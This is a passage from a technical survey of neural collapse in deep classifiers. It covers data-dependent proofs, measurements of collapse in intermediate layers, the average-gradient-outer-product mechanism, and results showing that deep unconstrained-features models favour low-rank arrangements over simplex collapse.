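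A conserved quantity determines whether this can happen. As long as the kernel values stay fixed, a certain combination of WᵀW, the class means and the deviations is constant throughout training. If it is zero, then

WᵀW = A + DDᵀ/(κ_d − κ_c),

where A depends on the class means and has no negative eigenvalues. The classifier then detects every direction in which the features deviate, so the flow removes all the deviations. If the features also have an overall mean of zero, Seleznova and colleagues prove all four properties of neural collapse.

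They tested this with VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR10, using many learning rates and three kinds of random initialization. Most networks with high test accuracy collapsed. Some reached comparable accuracy and nearly zero training error without collapsing, and in those networks WᵀW lacked the alignment with the feature terms that the theorem requires. This supports using the conserved quantity to distinguish networks that collapse from those that don't, although the experiments used weight decay and the theorem does not include it.

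The kernel assumption remains unexplained. Trained networks develop approximate blocks of this kind, but individual values within the blocks vary a lot. The assumption also means that the network already treats examples of the same class as similar, which is a large part of what a theory of collapse should explain. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* similarly objects that it is unclear whether training produces this structure.

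### Two linear layers at the end

Jacot and colleagues make no assumption about the kernel. They study networks that end in two or more linear layers, with no nonlinear function between them. In the simplest case, the earlier layers produce a matrix G with one column per example, a linear layer V turns it into the features H = VG, and the classifier W produces the logits WVG. Their argument for NC1 has three steps.

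First, weight decay balances the two layers. Under gradient flow with weight decay λ,

d/dt (WᵀW − VVᵀ) = −2λ (WᵀW − VVᵀ).

The loss depends on V and W only through their product, so it affects WᵀW and VVᵀ equally and cancels out of this equation. The difference between WᵀW and VVᵀ therefore decays like exp(−2λt) for any data. With λ = 0.001, it halves every 347 units of time.

Second, balance restricts the features. If WᵀW = VVᵀ, the columns of V lie in the row space of W, and so do the features VG. The features therefore cannot vary in a direction that has no effect on the classifier's output.

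Third, fitting the labels removes the remaining variation. Since the features lie in the row space of W, applying the pseudo-inverse W⁺ to the logits recovers them exactly. If the logits equal the targets Y, the features are

H = W⁺Y.

All examples of a class have the same target, so they have the same features. This argument does not require inputs within a class to be similar, so it also applies to random labels as long as the network can fit them.

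Both conditions hold only approximately. Weight decay keeps the logits from matching the targets exactly, and the layers never become perfectly balanced in finite time. Jacot and colleagues bound the NC1 ratio in terms of these two errors, then show that gradient descent makes both small. The loss first falls in a time proportional to log(1/λ), but balancing the layers takes much longer, roughly in proportion to 1/λ. Weaker weight decay allows a closer fit but slows the balancing.

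The convergence proof requires strong assumptions. The first layer must have at least as many units as there are training examples, which means 50,000 units for CIFAR-10, and the layers after the second must not get wider. The activation function must be smooth, with a slope that never falls below a positive constant, which rules out ReLU. The loss is the squared error. The random initial weights must satisfy an inequality, which can be guaranteed by making them small in the second layer and large in the others.

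NC2 and NC3 also require W to stretch all its directions about equally, which means that its condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest nonzero singular value, must be close to 1. If the network ends in m balanced linear layers whose product has condition number κ, then W has condition number κ^(1/m). For κ = 100, this is 10 with two linear layers and about 1.6 with ten. As the number of linear layers grows, the class means approach perpendicular vectors and the classifier aligns with them.

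However, κ must not grow with m. Jacot and colleagues prove that it does not for global minima of the penalized loss, and they derive a bound for networks that nearly fit the data and remain stable at large learning rates. They do not prove that gradient descent reaches either kind of solution from the starting point their NC1 theorem covers.

Jacot and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST and ResNet20 networks on CIFAR-10, with up to six linear layers at the end. Adding linear layers made the class means in the last layer more nearly perpendicular but changed NC1 little. This agrees with the theory, but ordinary classifiers have only one linear layer after the last nonlinear function. They also found that as networks got deeper, the nonlinear layers became more balanced and relied less on the ReLU, which could bring an ordinary deep network closer to their setting. But the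 last nonlinear layers, where the proof requires linearity, always relied heavily on the ReLU.

### NC1 without balanced layers

Balance is sufficient for this argument but not necessary. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* studies a three-layer network whose features are an average over infinitely many neurons,

h(x) = average of a σ(⟨u, x⟩),

where u holds a neuron's incoming weights, a holds its outgoing weights and σ is a smooth, bounded function. A linear classifier W follows. Theorists call this infinite-width limit the mean-field regime. Unlike the limit in which the tangent kernel stays constant, it allows the network to learn new features.

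At a stationary point, weight decay on a neuron's outgoing weights cancels the gradient of the loss. This gradient is a combination of the rows of the classifier W, so the outgoing weights are too, apart from a noise term that averages out over the neurons. The features therefore lie in the row space of W, as they do for balanced layers. If the loss is also small, they must be close to W⁺Y. The resulting bound on NC1 depends on the remaining loss and gradient, and it applies to any training method that makes both small.

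Gradient flow makes both small in this model. The training includes random noise, and the proof multiplies the network's output by a sufficiently large constant. For any chosen level, if the noise and weight decay are weak enough, the NC1 ratio is below that level after long enough training, except during periods of finite total length.

One input coordinate must be nonzero and different for every training example. A set of more than 255 raw images with 8-bit pixels violates this condition, although adding a little noise to the same pixel in every image would satisfy it. The condition doesn't require images of the same class to be similar.

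Two experiments check that NC1 can occur without balance. One sorted MNIST digits into three classes by their remainder after division by 3, and kept the classifier fixed at its starting value. The four runs ended with an imbalance between 0.59 and 0.85, where zero means the layers are proportionally balanced, but their NC1 ratio still fell to a low value. The other experiment trained the three-layer network on features from a pretrained ResNet50, for three groups of CIFAR-100 classes. The imbalance was between 0.28 and 0.54, and the NC1 ratio again became small. The theory doesn't cover NC2, NC3, or networks with a nonlinear function between the last two layers.

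### A ReLU before the classifier

Min and colleagues allow the features to be a nonlinear function of the inputs, but they need a strong assumption about the data. Their network has a single hidden layer of ReLU neurons followed by a classifier. The inputs must be orthogonally separable, meaning that two inputs have a positive inner product if they belong to the same class and a negative one otherwise. Images with nonnegative pixel values cannot satisfy this condition unless they are centered first. Min and colleagues report that simple real data satisfy it approximately.

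They use gradient flow on cross-entropy without weight decay, starting from very small weights. Early in training, the weights stay small but rotate. Each neuron either turns toward the average input of one class or becomes inactive on all the training data. An active neuron then responds only to its own class, so the features of different classes are perpendicular.

From then on, the loss splits into a separate problem for each class. Within its own class a ReLU neuron acts as a linear function, so each problem is a two-layer linear network. As the weights grow without limit, the weight matrices for each class approach rank one in direction. Up to a common factor that grows with time, the features of an example x in class k become

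h(x) = s_k ⟨u_k, x⟩ φ_k.

Here φ_k is a direction in feature space, perpendicular to those of the other classes, and s_k is a constant. The unit vector u_k is the direction in input space that maximizes the smallest projection of any class-k example.

The features of a class point in the same direction, but their lengths depend on the input through ⟨u_k, x⟩, so this is not strictly NC1. Suppose there are two balanced classes with s_1 = s_2, and in each class half of the projections equal 1 and half equal 2. The ratio of within-class to between-class spread then stays at 0.22 however long training continues. If a normalization layer rescaled every feature vector to the same length, the collapse would be complete.

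The other properties also change form. The perpendicular class directions become a simplex after centering, and the classifier aligns with the centered directions, weighted by the s_k. The classifier forms an exact simplex only if the s_k are equal. For more than two classes, the theorem also requires a stricter separation condition and an initialization in which each neuron already favors one class.

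This result describes the course of training without relying on free features, weight decay or a very wide layer. But the data are so easy to separate that we can infer little from the result about natural images, where photographs from different classes can look very similar.

### Very deep networks make features almost free

*Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* defends the unconstrained features model more directly. It proves that certain types of very deep networks can produce any desired set of features with almost no weight decay penalty, so the global minimum of the full network approaches that of a model with free features. The proof relies on residual connections, which add a block's output to its input.

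The simplest version has one number as input and no nonlinear function. Suppose each of L blocks multiplies its input by 1 + x, where x is the block's weight, and together the blocks must multiply the original input by e ≈ 2.718. With one block, x = 1.718 and x² = 2.95. With ten blocks, x = 0.105 and the squared weights add up to 0.11. With a hundred blocks, they add up to 0.01. Each weight shrinks like 1/L, so its square shrinks like 1/L², and the total penalty falls like 1/L.

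The full argument starts by splitting the penalized loss into two parts. The first is the average loss plus the penalty on the classifier, and the second is the penalty on the blocks before the classifier. The networks use LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of each feature vector's entries and rescales the vector to a fixed length, so the features need no penalty of their own. The first part is therefore a free-features problem in which every feature vector has length √d and entries that sum to zero. The second part cannot be negative, so the full network's total loss cannot be lower than this problem's minimum.

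A construction then shows that the network can get arbitrarily close to that minimum. The construction divides the blocks into one group per training example. Each group moves its example along a smooth path to that example's ideal position and leaves the others where they are. As in the one-number case, the total penalty for each movement approaches zero as the movement is spread over more blocks.

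The lowest total for the full network therefore tends to the minimum of the free-features problem. Any sequence of features and classifiers whose total approaches that minimum must also approach the set of solutions that attain it. These solutions are collapsed simplexes for cross-entropy, and collapsed features with perpendicular class means for squared error without a bias in the last layer.

The theorem requires only that the training inputs be distinct, or, for transformers, that identical contexts have the same label. Random labels on distinct images meet this condition. The result does not otherwise depend on the inputs because, with enough depth, moving any example anywhere adds little to the representation cost, so that cost no longer favors one arrangement over another.

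This justifies using the free-features model to find global minima, but not the model's account of training. Trained networks are unlikely to use the construction in the proof, which moves the training examples one at a time and so would need at least 50,000 blocks on CIFAR-10.

The strongest version of the theorem also assumes a single weight matrix in each residual block (or, in a transformer, in the fully connected part of each block). Standard transformers have two matrices there. In the one-number example, a block with two weights x multiplies its input by 1 + x². To reach a factor of e, the squared weights must add up to 2.10 with ten blocks and 2.01 with a hundred, so adding depth no longer makes the weight-decay penalty for computing the features small. For two matrices, the theorem holds only if the weight decay in all layers but the last shrinks faster than 1/log L. This restriction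 is necessary because, with constant weight decay, the minimum does not approach collapse for some datasets.

For the single-matrix case, the extra penalty shrinks like 1/L. The distance from collapse at the minimum shrinks roughly like 1/√L, so halving it takes about four times as many blocks. The paper tested the effect of depth by training ResNets and transformers with 2 to 34 blocks for 5,000 epochs on MNIST, CIFAR10 and IMDB movie reviews. The collapse measures at the end of training improved with depth, for ResNets roughly as a power of the number of blocks. The IMDB results include only the runs that converged. These experiments suggest that depth also promotes collapse in moderate-sized networks trained by gradient descent, which the theorem does not cover.

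### Traces of the inputs within collapsed classes

Yang and colleagues showed that collapsed features can still carry information about the inputs. They merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs of unrelated classes, such as airplanes with dogs and cats with ships, and trained a ResNet-18 on the merged labels. Its features first formed ten clusters, one for each original class, and only later gathered into five. After 1,000 epochs, each of the five clusters still contained two smaller ones.

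The clustering algorithm that recovered the original classes worked on a two-dimensional projection of the features within each merged class. A linear classifier trained to predict the resulting ten groups from the full features reached over 93% accuracy on the original ten-class test set, about the same as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. The original labels were used only to match each group to a class, by choosing the assignment with the highest accuracy.

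The remaining structure reflects how similar the inputs are. Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the 20 official categories of CIFAR-100, each combining five related classes. In the vehicle category, the representations of bicycles and motorcycles overlapped but lay apart from those of buses, pickup trucks and trains. When Yang and colleagues merged the classes at random instead, the original classes were much easier to tell apart.

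They also did the reverse, splitting each CIFAR-10 class at random into two labels. The two halves of a class do not differ systematically, so the network can only memorize which image has which label. At the end of training, the two halves of an original class were still closer to each other than to other classes, whereas a simplex would put all 20 new classes at equal distances. The inputs therefore affected the distances between classes, and so NC2, as well as the variation within classes.

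These findings are compatible with the theorems, which bound the size of the remaining variation or describe a limit. Even very small variation can have a clear pattern, and the projection that Yang and colleagues used preserves neighborhoods more than overall scale. Such a pattern could come from the logits, as the argument by Jacot and colleagues suggests. With balanced layers, the features equal W⁺ times the logits, so any variation in the logits within a class reappears in the features. Weight decay keeps the logits away from their targets, probably more so for images that are hard to fit.

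Yang and colleagues support their explanation with a theorem about a network with one hidden layer. The data come from four separate clusters, two for each label. After a certain number of gradient steps, the features of the four clusters remain distinct. The theorem applies when there are far more input dimensions than examples. It covers only a fixed stage of training, so it doesn't show that the structure would persist if training continued indefinitely.

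It is unclear how general the effect is. Yang and colleagues saw it in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, and its strength depended on the learning rate and weight decay. An explanation will therefore have to account for the architecture and the training method as well as the inputs.

The table lists the assumptions and conclusions of the five data-dependent proofs. "Path" marks a conclusion about the course of training, and "minimum" marks one about the lowest value of the penalized loss.

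| Source | Network and data | Loss | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seleznova and colleagues | Any network whose tangent kernel has the three-value block structure; balanced classes | Squared error, no weight decay | Path: NC1 to NC4, if the conserved quantity is zero and the features have mean zero |
| Jacot and colleagues | Very wide first layer, smooth activations, at least two final linear layers | Squared error, weight decay | Path: approximate NC1. Minimum: also perpendicular class means and NC3, as the number of linear layers grows |
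| *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* | Three layers, the first infinitely wide; inputs that all differ in one coordinate | Squared error, weight decay, noise | Path: approximate NC1 |
| Min and colleagues | Two-layer ReLU network with a small start; orthogonally separable inputs | Cross-entropy, no weight decay | Path: one direction per class, perpendicular class directions, aligned classifier |
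| *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* | Very deep ResNets and transformers with LayerNorm; distinct inputs | Cross-entropy or squared error, weight decay | Minimum: approximate NC1 to NC3; with two matrices per block, only if weight decay before the last layer vanishes with depth |

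## How much collapse is found in intermediate layers?

Most of the theorems so far concern the features just before the classifier. Researchers can apply the same measures to an earlier layer by computing class means and covariances from its outputs on the training examples. Those who have done this found that classes usually tighten gradually from layer to layer. Their results differ on how evenly this tightening is spread across layers and on whether a simplex forms before the end of the network.

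### A constant factor per layer

He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, reported the most regular pattern. They computed the trace of Σ_W Σ_B⁺ after each layer and called it the separation fuzziness, D_l. For balanced classes, it is K times the variability measure that Papyan and colleagues used. In trained feedforward networks (plain stacks of fully connected layers), they found

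D_l ≈ ρ^l D_0,

where D_0 is the value for the raw inputs and ρ is a constant between 0 and 1.

Suppose ρ = 0.5 and D_0 = 10. The fuzziness is then 5 after one layer, 2.5 after two and about 0.01 after ten, which is about a thousandfold reduction. Since D compares squared distances, the typical distance of an example from its class mean shrinks about 32-fold over the ten layers, relative to the distances between classes.

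The decay can be much slower. In a 20-layer network trained on Fashion-MNIST with Adam, ρ was 0.818, so D halved every three and a half layers. The 19 layers before the output reduced D about 45-fold, and a thousandfold reduction at this rate would take 34 layers.

The law fit very closely across networks with 4, 8 and 20 layers and three optimizers, with correlations between log D_l and l from −0.997 to −1. But these networks had only 100 units per layer and were trained on 1,000 images shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels. He and Su also chose the learning rate that gave the best fit, so the correlations show how well the law can hold more than how well it usually holds. They saw the same pattern at several fixed learning rates, on CIFAR-10 and with classes of unequal size.

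The pattern develops during training. At the start, D can increase with depth. The lower layers learn to reduce it first, and the upper layers do so later. In the 20-layer network, the decay of D with depth was nearly geometric by epoch 100, but D in the last layer did not settle until after epoch 400.

More layers did not always give tighter classes, because ρ can rise with depth. The 20-layer networks ended with a higher D than the 8-layer ones. The final D was lowest with 6 layers for MNIST, 10 for Fashion-MNIST and 12 for CIFAR-10, so harder datasets benefited from more layers.

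He and Su point out that equal steps make the total reduction in D least sensitive to a disturbance of the weights that adds the same small ε to every ratio D_(l+1)/D_l. The total reduction is the product of these ratios. For example, two layers with ratios of 0.5 and two layers with ratios of 0.25 and 1 both reduce D fourfold, but the disturbance changes the product by about ε in the first case and 1.25ε in the second. This doesn't explain why training would produce equal ratios, and He and Su leave the mechanism open.

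### Which properties appear before the last layer

Two other groups measured more of the four properties, both in networks trained with the squared error. *Feature learning in deep classifiers through Intermediate Neural Collapse* (Rangamani, Lindegaard and colleagues, 2023) covers fully connected networks with 10 hidden layers, convolutional networks with 20 convolutional stages and ResNets with 18 to 50 layers, trained on MNIST, FashionMNIST, SVHN and CIFAR10. *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks* (Parker, Onal and colleagues, 2023) uses a six-layer fully connected network, VGG11 and ResNet18 on the same four datasets and CIFAR100.

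Reduced within-class variability (NC1) appears earliest. Rangamani and colleagues call a layer collapsed if the spread within classes makes up less than about 20% of the total spread. This criterion is loose because it allows the within-class spread to be up to about a quarter of the between-class spread. In their main experiments, all layers beyond a certain depth in each network met the criterion. Parker and colleagues found that variability fell through the shallower layers and then leveled off.

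The plotting scale may explain part of the apparent conflict between this plateau and a constant factor of decay per layer. With ρ = 0.5, the first three of ten layers remove 87.5% of the original fuzziness, so even geometric decay looks like an early drop and a plateau unless the scale is logarithmic. The training also differed, with He and Su using a weight decay of 5×10⁻⁴, fifty times that of Parker and colleagues. *Spring block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks* proposes a simple physical model in which the amount of noise and nonlinearity determines whether all layers contribute equally to separating the classes or the shallow or deep ones contribute more. The model could accommodate both patterns, but it is an analogy chosen to match the behavior of networks, and its equations are not derived from the training rule.

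The nearest-mean property (NC4) appears at a depth that depends on the data. Parker and colleagues compared the network's final prediction with the class whose mean was nearest at each layer. On MNIST and SVHN, the two agreed on all training images in fairly shallow layers, but on CIFAR100 only in the final ones. *On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks* reports that in fully connected and convolutional networks beyond a certain depth, the nearest-mean rule separates the classes almost perfectly in all the top layers.

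The simplex (NC2) emerges in later layers. Parker and colleagues found that the class means kept spreading apart through the full depth of the network, with a clearer trend for their angles than for their lengths. Rangamani and colleagues saw a clear simplex only in the deepest layers. In the earlier collapsed layers, the angles between class means still varied, especially in convolutional networks. The standard deviation of the cosines shows this variation, while their average is uninformative after centering.

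Alignment (NC3) needs a different definition in hidden layers because their weight matrices do not have one row per class. Rangamani and colleagues compared the subspace spanned by the centered class means with the subspace spanned by the K input directions that the next weight matrix stretches most. The two subspaces were most closely aligned in the collapsed layers and, in ResNets, just before a residual connection. In the collapsed layers of the fully connected networks and ResNets, the K largest singular values were also nearly equal and much larger than the rest, so these layers mostly transmit K directions. Parker and colleagues did not measure NC3.

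These results suggest that the top layers have little left to learn. Rangamani and colleagues tested this on MNIST and FashionMNIST by fixing the top layers of a ten-layer network as simplexes and training the others. Fixing layers 7 to 10 did not reduce accuracy, but fixing more layers did. In a hidden layer of width m, the fixed matrix was a multiple of I − 11ᵀ/m, which only subtracts the average of a vector's entries. Before normalization and the ReLU, the layer therefore leaves its input nearly unchanged. The experiment shows that six trained layers were enough for these datasets, but it provides little evidence about whether a simplex is a good choice for hidden layers.

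### Where the pattern is weak or absent

Batch normalization appears to be necessary for the constant factor. He and Su inserted it after every fully connected layer, and the law disappeared when they left it out. In residual networks, the law held when measured across blocks of two or three layers, but not across individual layers. The block-level pattern was less clear in ResNet18 than in shallower residual networks. The law did not hold in BERT, an early transformer language model, perhaps because BERT computes features for pieces of words while the labels in the test applied to whole sentences.

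Parker and colleagues also found an exception in CIFAR100, where variability in the hidden layers did not clearly decrease during training and the measurements were noisy. They suggest testing other difficult datasets. Their other four datasets have only ten classes each, so the result could reflect the number of classes as well as the difficulty of the images.

Rangamani and colleagues trained two convolutional networks that did not collapse, one on CIFAR10 and one on FashionMNIST, for 600 epochs each. Variability stayed high until the last layer, the class means did not form a simplex, and the nearest-mean rule failed in the hidden layers. They found these networks while searching for the settings that produced the most collapse, so their main results come from settings chosen because they favored collapse.

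*Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) reports a version of collapse before the last layer in several types of networks that predict continuous values rather than classes. In the collapsed layers, the features lie in a subspace with as many dimensions as the target, and their covariance aligns with that of the target.

### A mechanism based on gradients

*Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* notes that models with free features cannot describe how collapse progresses with depth. Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues (2024), in *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse*, propose a mechanism that acts at each layer and uses the data. Let f be a predictor with K outputs, and let J(x) be the d × K matrix of their derivatives with respect to the input x. The average gradient outer product (AGOP) is

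M = average over training examples of J(x) J(x)ᵀ.

For a unit vector v, vᵀMv is the total squared rate at which the outputs change as x moves along v, averaged over the examples. M is therefore largest in the directions that most affect the prediction, and multiplying the data by M^½ shrinks the other directions relative to these.

Suppose classes differ only in the first of two coordinates, examples of the same class differ only in the second, and M is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.5. Multiplying by M^½ then halves the within-class variance and leaves the between-class variance unchanged. Ten layers with this M would reduce the ratio by a factor of 1,024, as in the example with ρ = 0.5.

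Beaglehole and colleagues studied this in the Deep Recursive Feature Machine, or Deep RFM, a layered model that does not use gradient descent. Each layer works as follows:

- It fits the labels with kernel regression, which predicts from similarities to the training examples.
- It computes M for this predictor and multiplies the data by M^½.
- It applies a random, untrained nonlinear map and passes the result to the next layer.

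On CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN, the data were close to a fully collapsed simplex after 18 layers. All the reduction in variability came from M^½, and the random map partly undid it.

The linear case shows why the projection works. If f(x) = βᵀx fits the labels exactly, then M = ββᵀ, and the inner product between two transformed examples is

(M^½x)ᵀ(M^½x′) = (βᵀx)ᵀ(βᵀx′) = yᵀy′.

With one-hot labels, this is 1 for examples of the same class and 0 otherwise. A single projection therefore gives NC1 and perpendicular class means, which form a simplex after centering. Beaglehole and colleagues prove that, for nearly linear kernels, the distance from this collapsed state shrinks by at least a constant factor per layer, up to a small error.

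### Does the mechanism operate in ordinary networks?

To apply this to networks trained by gradient descent, Beaglehole and colleagues rely on the neural feature ansatz, an earlier observation that a layer's matrix WᵀW is nearly proportional to the AGOP with respect to that layer's inputs, or to a power of that AGOP. They trained fully connected networks, VGGs and ResNets on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, starting from small weights. The VGGs and ResNets had five fully connected layers in place of the usual classifier.

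They then split each fully connected layer, with weights W = USVᵀ, into two steps. The first multiplies the features by SVᵀ, which depends only on WᵀW. The second rotates them by U and applies the ReLU. Most of the reduction in variability occurred in the first step.

This is good evidence that the weights remove most of the within-class variation in these networks, but the evidence for a link to the AGOP is weaker. The average correlation between WᵀW and the square root of the AGOP was 0.74, both for ResNet on CIFAR-10 and for the fully connected network on MNIST. Beaglehole and colleagues compare this with a value of about 0.04 for random directions. That baseline seems too low, because the gradient with respect to a layer's input passes through the layer's own weights. The AGOP therefore has the form WᵀGW, where G depends on the later layers, so it is related to WᵀW by construction. A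 more direct test would replace WᵀW with the AGOP and measure how much variability it removes.

He and Su, by contrast, consider the nonlinear function crucial. The two groups disagree partly because they measure collapse differently. He and Su describe their measure, fuzziness, as roughly unchanged by linear maps. Beaglehole and colleagues divide the trace of Σ_W by the trace of Σ_B, which also counts spread in directions that the class means do not span. In the two-coordinate example, shrinking the second coordinate lowers this ratio but leaves the fuzziness at zero. When collapse is measured by the ratio of traces, a network can collapse gradually without a nonlinear function. *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (2023) proves that this ratio decays at least geometrically across the layers of a linear network, under conditions that include an exact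 fit to the labels. Beaglehole and colleagues agree that real networks need the ReLU to fit the data.

### What the mechanism assumes about the data

Unlike the unconstrained features model, the AGOP depends on the inputs, through a predictor fitted to them, but the theorem about Deep RFM uses little information about the data. It assumes that the vectors of all training examples are linearly independent, which requires at least as many dimensions as examples. A linear function can then fit any labels, so the theorem gives the same collapsed state for shuffled labels as for real ones. Beaglehole and colleagues say that overparameterized networks routinely have enough features for this, but their Deep RFM experiments used 1,024 or 4,096 random features for 50,000 images.

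Beaglehole and colleagues also prove a result that is closer to the loss-based explanations. Kernel regression depends on a kernel matrix, which holds the similarities between examples. Among all valid kernel matrices with nonnegative entries and ones on the diagonal, the unique minimizer of the penalized regression loss has similarity 1 within classes and 0 between them. This result treats the similarities as free variables, much as the unconstrained features model treats the features. They connect it to Deep RFM only by an informal argument.

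For Deep RFM, the theory derives collapse layer by layer. For ordinary networks, it depends on the neural feature ansatz, an empirical regularity that itself needs to be derived from gradient descent. The theory also covers less of the geometry in these networks. In the networks that Beaglehole and colleagues trained, variability fell across the layers, but strong progress toward a simplex occurred only in the last one. They attribute this to the small starting weights, which lead training toward low-rank weight matrices, and note that Rangamani and Parker and their colleagues started from larger weights.

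## Does the loss favor collapse at every layer?

In trained networks, classes usually tighten from layer to layer, but a clear simplex often appears only near the output. The unconstrained features model cannot explain either pattern because it has only one weight matrix. In versions of the model with more layers, collapse at every layer no longer gives the lowest possible loss once there are enough layers and classes, although gradient descent often ends there anyway.

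### Adding layers to the model

The deep unconstrained features model, or deep UFM, keeps the free features H but passes them through L weight matrices instead of one. In its linear version, the logits are

Z = W_L W_(L−1) ⋯ W_1 H,

and the objective is the average loss plus λ/2 times the sum of the squared entries of all L + 1 matrices. For L = 1 this is the ordinary model. Other versions apply a ReLU after every weight matrix except the last. The free features stand for the output of a large, flexible network such as a ResNet. The L matrices stand for the head, a stack of fully connected layers on top of it. Deep neural collapse means that NC1, NC2 and NC3 hold at the successive layers of the head.

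The first result for many nonlinear layers supported deep collapse. Súkeník, Mondelli and Lampert (2023), in *Deep Neural Collapse Is Provably Optimal for the Deep Unconstrained Features Model*, considered two classes, squared error and ReLU layers without biases, so NC2 here means perpendicular class means. They proved that, at any depth, every global minimum is collapsed, except that H and W_1 need not satisfy NC2 or NC3. If all the penalties equal λ, the condition is

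n λ^(L+1) < (L−1)^(L−1) / (2^(L+1) L^(2L)).

For three weight matrices and 100 examples per class, this allows any λ below 0.043. Above the limit, the best solution sets every matrix to zero.

The proof solves for one matrix at a time, starting from the last. At each step, the lowest achievable loss depends on the features only through their singular values. With two classes, each layer has two singular values, and the objective splits into two identical problems, one for each singular value. Since each problem has a single best solution, the two singular values are equal, which makes the class means perpendicular and equal in length.

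Dang and colleagues had already proved that collapse is optimal under squared error for any number of linear layers, and Tirer and Bruna had proved the same for two layers with a ReLU between them. Tirer and Bruna's theorem relies on an assumption about the optimum, which they checked only in experiments, as Súkeník and colleagues point out.

### Ten classes in five dimensions

A year later, the same three researchers found that their result does not extend to more classes. *Neural Collapse versus Low-Rank Bias* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2024) again uses squared error, ReLU layers and a penalty on every matrix. For L = 3 with at least ten classes, or L ≥ 4 with at least six, it constructs a solution with a lower loss than any collapsed one, provided that every layer is at least K wide. The paper states that collapse is optimal if either the number of layers or the number of classes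 is two, so its abstract is too broad in saying that collapse stops being optimal beyond "two layers or two classes". In the paper's experiments, collapse stopped being optimal at seven classes for L = 3 and at three classes for L ≥ 4.

With ten classes, for example, the construction uses five coordinates. These form ten different pairs, so each class gets its own pair. In the intermediate layers, the class with the pair {1, 2} has the same positive value in coordinates 1 and 2 and zeros elsewhere. The features then span five dimensions instead of ten, and the ReLU leaves them unchanged because none of their values are negative.

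The final logits still have to match ten linearly independent targets, which no linear map from five dimensions can do. The last ReLU makes this possible. Its input has one unit for each pair of coordinates. The unit for {1, 2} gives coordinates 1 and 2 a weight of −1 and the other three a weight of +1. Up to scale, its value is −2 for its own class, 0 for a class that shares one coordinate with it, and 2 for a class that shares none. The ReLU changes the −2 to 0, which makes the ten class vectors linearly independent, so the last matrix can fit all ten targets.

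In general, r coordinates are enough for r(r−1)/2 classes, so 45 would be enough for 990. But the proven advantage grows slowly with the number of classes, K. For L = 4, the ratio of the new loss to the collapsed loss falls at least as fast as K^(−1/10). For L = 3, the bound does not shrink with K, although the measured gap was large when there were many classes.

The loss still favors NC1, since giving all examples of a class the same features uses no extra dimensions. Súkeník and colleagues prove in the 2024 paper that every global minimum has identical last-layer features within each class, and they obtain an approximate version for earlier layers with a smoothed ReLU. The failure concerns the arrangement of the class means.

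### Why fewer directions cost less

Garrod and Keating (2024) extended the reversal to cross-entropy in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*. In the linear deep UFM with d ≥ K, no collapsed solution is a global minimum if L = 2 and K ≥ 6, or if L ≥ 3 and K ≥ 4. With ReLU layers, they proved the same for L = 4 with K > 16 and for L ≥ 5 with K ≥ 10, under the added assumption that the ReLU does not shrink the mean of all the features relative to the differences between classes.

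Linear layers are enough for the reversal under cross-entropy but not under squared error. Squared error is small only when the logits closely match K independent targets, so the logit matrix needs rank K. Cross-entropy is small whenever every correct logit is far enough above the others, which a matrix of much lower rank can achieve.

The penalty explains why a lower rank is an advantage. Among all ways of writing Z as a product of L + 1 matrices, the smallest possible sum of squared entries is

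(L+1) Σ_i σ_i^(2/(L+1)),

where the σ_i are the singular values of Z. For L = 1 this is twice the nuclear norm from the ordinary model. As L grows, the exponent approaches zero, and every nonzero singular value costs nearly the same regardless of its size. A singular value of 100 contributes 100 to the sum for L = 1, 10 for L = 3 and only 1.6 for L = 19. In a deep head, the penalty therefore mostly counts the nonzero singular values, and their number is the rank. This preference for few directions is the low-rank bias.

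Garrod and Keating prove their theorem for an even number of classes by arranging the classes in opposite pairs, each pair on its own axis, with all the axes perpendicular. This uses K/2 dimensions instead of K−1. For four classes, the arrangement is the square from the earlier sections, which was always worse than the tetrahedron when L was 1. The table repeats that comparison for deeper heads, with 100 examples per class and all penalties at 0.001. The middle columns give the squared norm that each matrix needs for a margin of 1 with one example per class.

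| L | Norm², tetrahedron | Norm², square | Lowest total, tetrahedron | Lowest total, square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.168 | 0.196 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.17 | 0.076 | 0.077 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.83 | 0.053 | 0.049 |
| 10 | 3 | 2.27 | 0.038 | 0.028 |

The square needs less norm than the simplex when L ≥ 3. For any even K, opposite pairs need less norm than the simplex when 2^(2/(L+1)) < 2(1 − 1/K), which gives the conditions in the theorem.

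Deeper heads strengthen the bias further. Garrod and Keating show that any arrangement whose rank is higher than necessary has a higher loss than one of minimal rank once L is large enough. For more than two classes, the minimal rank is two. A logit matrix of rank one gives every example a multiple of the same vector u, so a class can be classified correctly only if its entry in u is the unique largest or unique smallest, which at most two classes can satisfy. If λ shrinks faster than 1/L, at most two singular values of the best logit matrix remain significant as L grows. Relative to the size of the matrix, the rest are zero or fall at least exponentially with L. If λ shrinks more slowly than 1/L, the penalties dominate and the whole logit matrix vanishes.

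### Angles and distances

The same effect appears when every matrix has a fixed size. Suppose that each of the L + 1 matrices has norm 1 and r equal singular values. Each singular value is then 1/√r, and if the matrices use matching directions, the singular values of their product are r^(−(L+1)/2). The product has norm r^(−L/2). A simplex uses K−1 directions, so compared with an arrangement of rank r, its logits have a norm smaller by the factor

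((K−1)/r)^(−L/2).

For K = 10, L = 3 and r = 2, this is 4.5^(−1.5), or about 0.105. Collapse reaches about a tenth of the norm because spreading a fixed norm over more directions weakens each one, and every multiplication compounds the weakening.

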